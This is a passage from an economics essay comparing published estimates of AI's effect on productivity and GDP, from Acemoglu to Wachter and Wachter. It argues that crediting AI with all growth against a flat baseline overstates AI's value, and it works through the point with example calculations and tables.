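Anthropic published a much higher estimate in November 2025. It had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without help. The average was about an hour and a half, and Claude seemed to reduce the time by around 80%. Scaled up to the whole economy, this implied that labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade, even if models never improved. But the estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's answers,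 and people bring Claude the tasks it is good at. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result because it sells Claude.

In the $30 trillion economy with a 1.9% baseline, Acemoglu's estimated gain would be worth about $0.25 trillion in year ten, Penn Wharton's about $0.5 trillion, Aghion and Bunel's median $2.5 trillion, and Anthropic's $6.9 trillion. With a flat baseline, AI's contribution would come to $8.0 trillion, more than any of these estimates, even though the economy grew by an ordinary 2.4% a year.

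Jones and Tonetti ask what happens as AI automates more tasks, and emphasize "weak links", the slow steps that hold back everything else. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He calculates that if software makes up 2% of GDP and AI made it unlimited and free, the country would be only about 2% richer, because people would still need houses, food and nurses. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds Jones's reasons for expecting slow progress strong, and stresses that they don't depend on doubting AI's abilities.

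Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and are on course to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If equipment lasts four years, the companies owned about $620 billion of it before the boom. The later spending is enough to replace what wears out and expand the total to *m* times its old size, where

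620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75) = 2,452

so *m* is about 2.7. In the model, that much equipment is worth buying only if the AI business has become 2.7 times as productive. AI made up about 3% of output before the boom, so growing to 2.7 times its size adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The model then allows a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One more jump brings the gain to about 20%, and two bring it to 58%.

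Wachter and Wachter hold the rest of the economy constant in these calculations to isolate AI's contribution. They expect about 19% of ordinary growth on top, so their 5% is a gain over an economy that grows by 2.5% a year, not over a flat one. Crediting AI with the combined 24% would overstate its effect more than fourfold, much as in the $30 trillion example.

Their forecast for the years after 2030 is different, because they infer total growth from share prices. A standard formula says that

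dividends ÷ share price = required return − growth of dividends

In May 2026, American companies' dividends were worth 1.06% of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of about 8%, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In their model, all of this growth comes from further jumps in AI, each of which multiplies productivity by 2.7. To produce that much growth, such a jump must have a 4% chance of happening each year. GDP growth in the model also approaches 7% as AI takes over the economy.

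This calculation does assume zero growth without AI, but dividends grew before AI and would presumably have kept growing without it. If 2.5 points of the 7% are ordinary growth, AI accounts for 4.5 points, and the chance of a jump falls to about 2.7% a year. The 7% also depends on the required return, which includes an assumed 5 points for the risk of owning shares. With 3 points instead, the same share prices would imply growth of less than 5%. Share buybacks also raise dividends per share without adding to GDP.

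The investment figures are better evidence, but they show only what executives believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the companies may be in a bubble, or may all be building for customers only one of them can win. They write that if the gains don't arrive, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

| Forecast | Method | Result | Gain or total growth? | AI it assumes |
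|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Savings by task | TFP 0.7% higher after ten years | Gain | Tools of 2022–2023 |
| CBO | Official projection | Output 1% higher in 2036 | Gain | As of late 2025 |
| Penn Wharton | Savings by task, spreading over time | GDP 1.5% higher in 2035 | Gain | Tools of 2023–2025 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Savings by task | 0.07 to 1.24 points a year | Gain | Tools of 2022–2023 |
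| Aghion and Bunel | Earlier technologies | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | Gain | None in particular |
| Anthropic | Time saved in conversations | 1.8 points a year | Gain | Claude in late 2025 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Model of automation | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Gain | Gradual automation |
| Wachter and Wachter, to 2030 | Investment plans | GDP 5%, 20% or 58% higher | Gain | Plans of early 2026, with up to two further jumps |
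| Wachter and Wachter, after 2030 | Share prices | 7% a year | Total growth | Repeated jumps |

Even without the last three rows, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 20, and the choice of baseline explains almost none of that gap. The forecasters disagree about how much work AI can do, how fast companies will adopt it and whether it will keep improving. Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest and among the oldest, which is a reason to expect the eventual figure to be higher.

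Total growth matters for some purposes, such as stabilizing the federal debt, because the government can tax growth whether or not AI caused it. Swagel estimated that real GDP would have to grow by 5% to 6% a year to stabilize the debt through growth alone. But estimating AI's value from a forecast of total growth requires subtracting the growth that would have happened without AI.

### If AI makes growth much faster

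In the $30 trillion example, using a zero-growth baseline overstates AI's contribution in year ten by $6.2 trillion, however fast the economy actually grows. That error makes up most of the estimated contribution when growth is 2.4%, but only a small part of it when growth is 10%.

| Actual growth | Output in year ten ($tn) | AI's value with a 0% baseline | AI's value with a 1.9% baseline | Ratio |
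|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 38.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 3% | 40.3 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 48.9 | 18.9 | 12.7 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 77.8 | 47.8 | 41.6 | 1.15 |

If the economy grew 10% a year with AI, it would matter little whether it would otherwise have grown by 0% or 2%. The baseline also matters less in Wachter and Wachter's more extreme scenarios. Counting ordinary growth as AI's would overstate the gain by a factor of about 4.5 in the mildest scenario but only 1.3 in the most extreme.

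Some economists take such growth seriously. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because the author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey traces most of this disagreement to weak links. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks will limit the whole economy however good AI becomes at the rest. If AI and robots can do all of them, the remaining limits are physical, such as energy and the time it takes to build things.

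Even a small chance of such an outcome can dominate an estimate of AI's expected value. A forecaster who gives a 15% chance to growth of 10% and an 85% chance to growth of 2.4%, both against a 1.9% baseline, would expect AI to add $7.8 trillion in year ten, with four fifths of that coming from the unlikely case. Critics can ask the forecaster why the chance is 15% and not 2%, and the answer would depend on evidence about what AI can do. Using the flat baseline gives nearly the same figure, $8.0 trillion, without any evidence about AI, because it assumes that the rest of the economy would have stopped growing.
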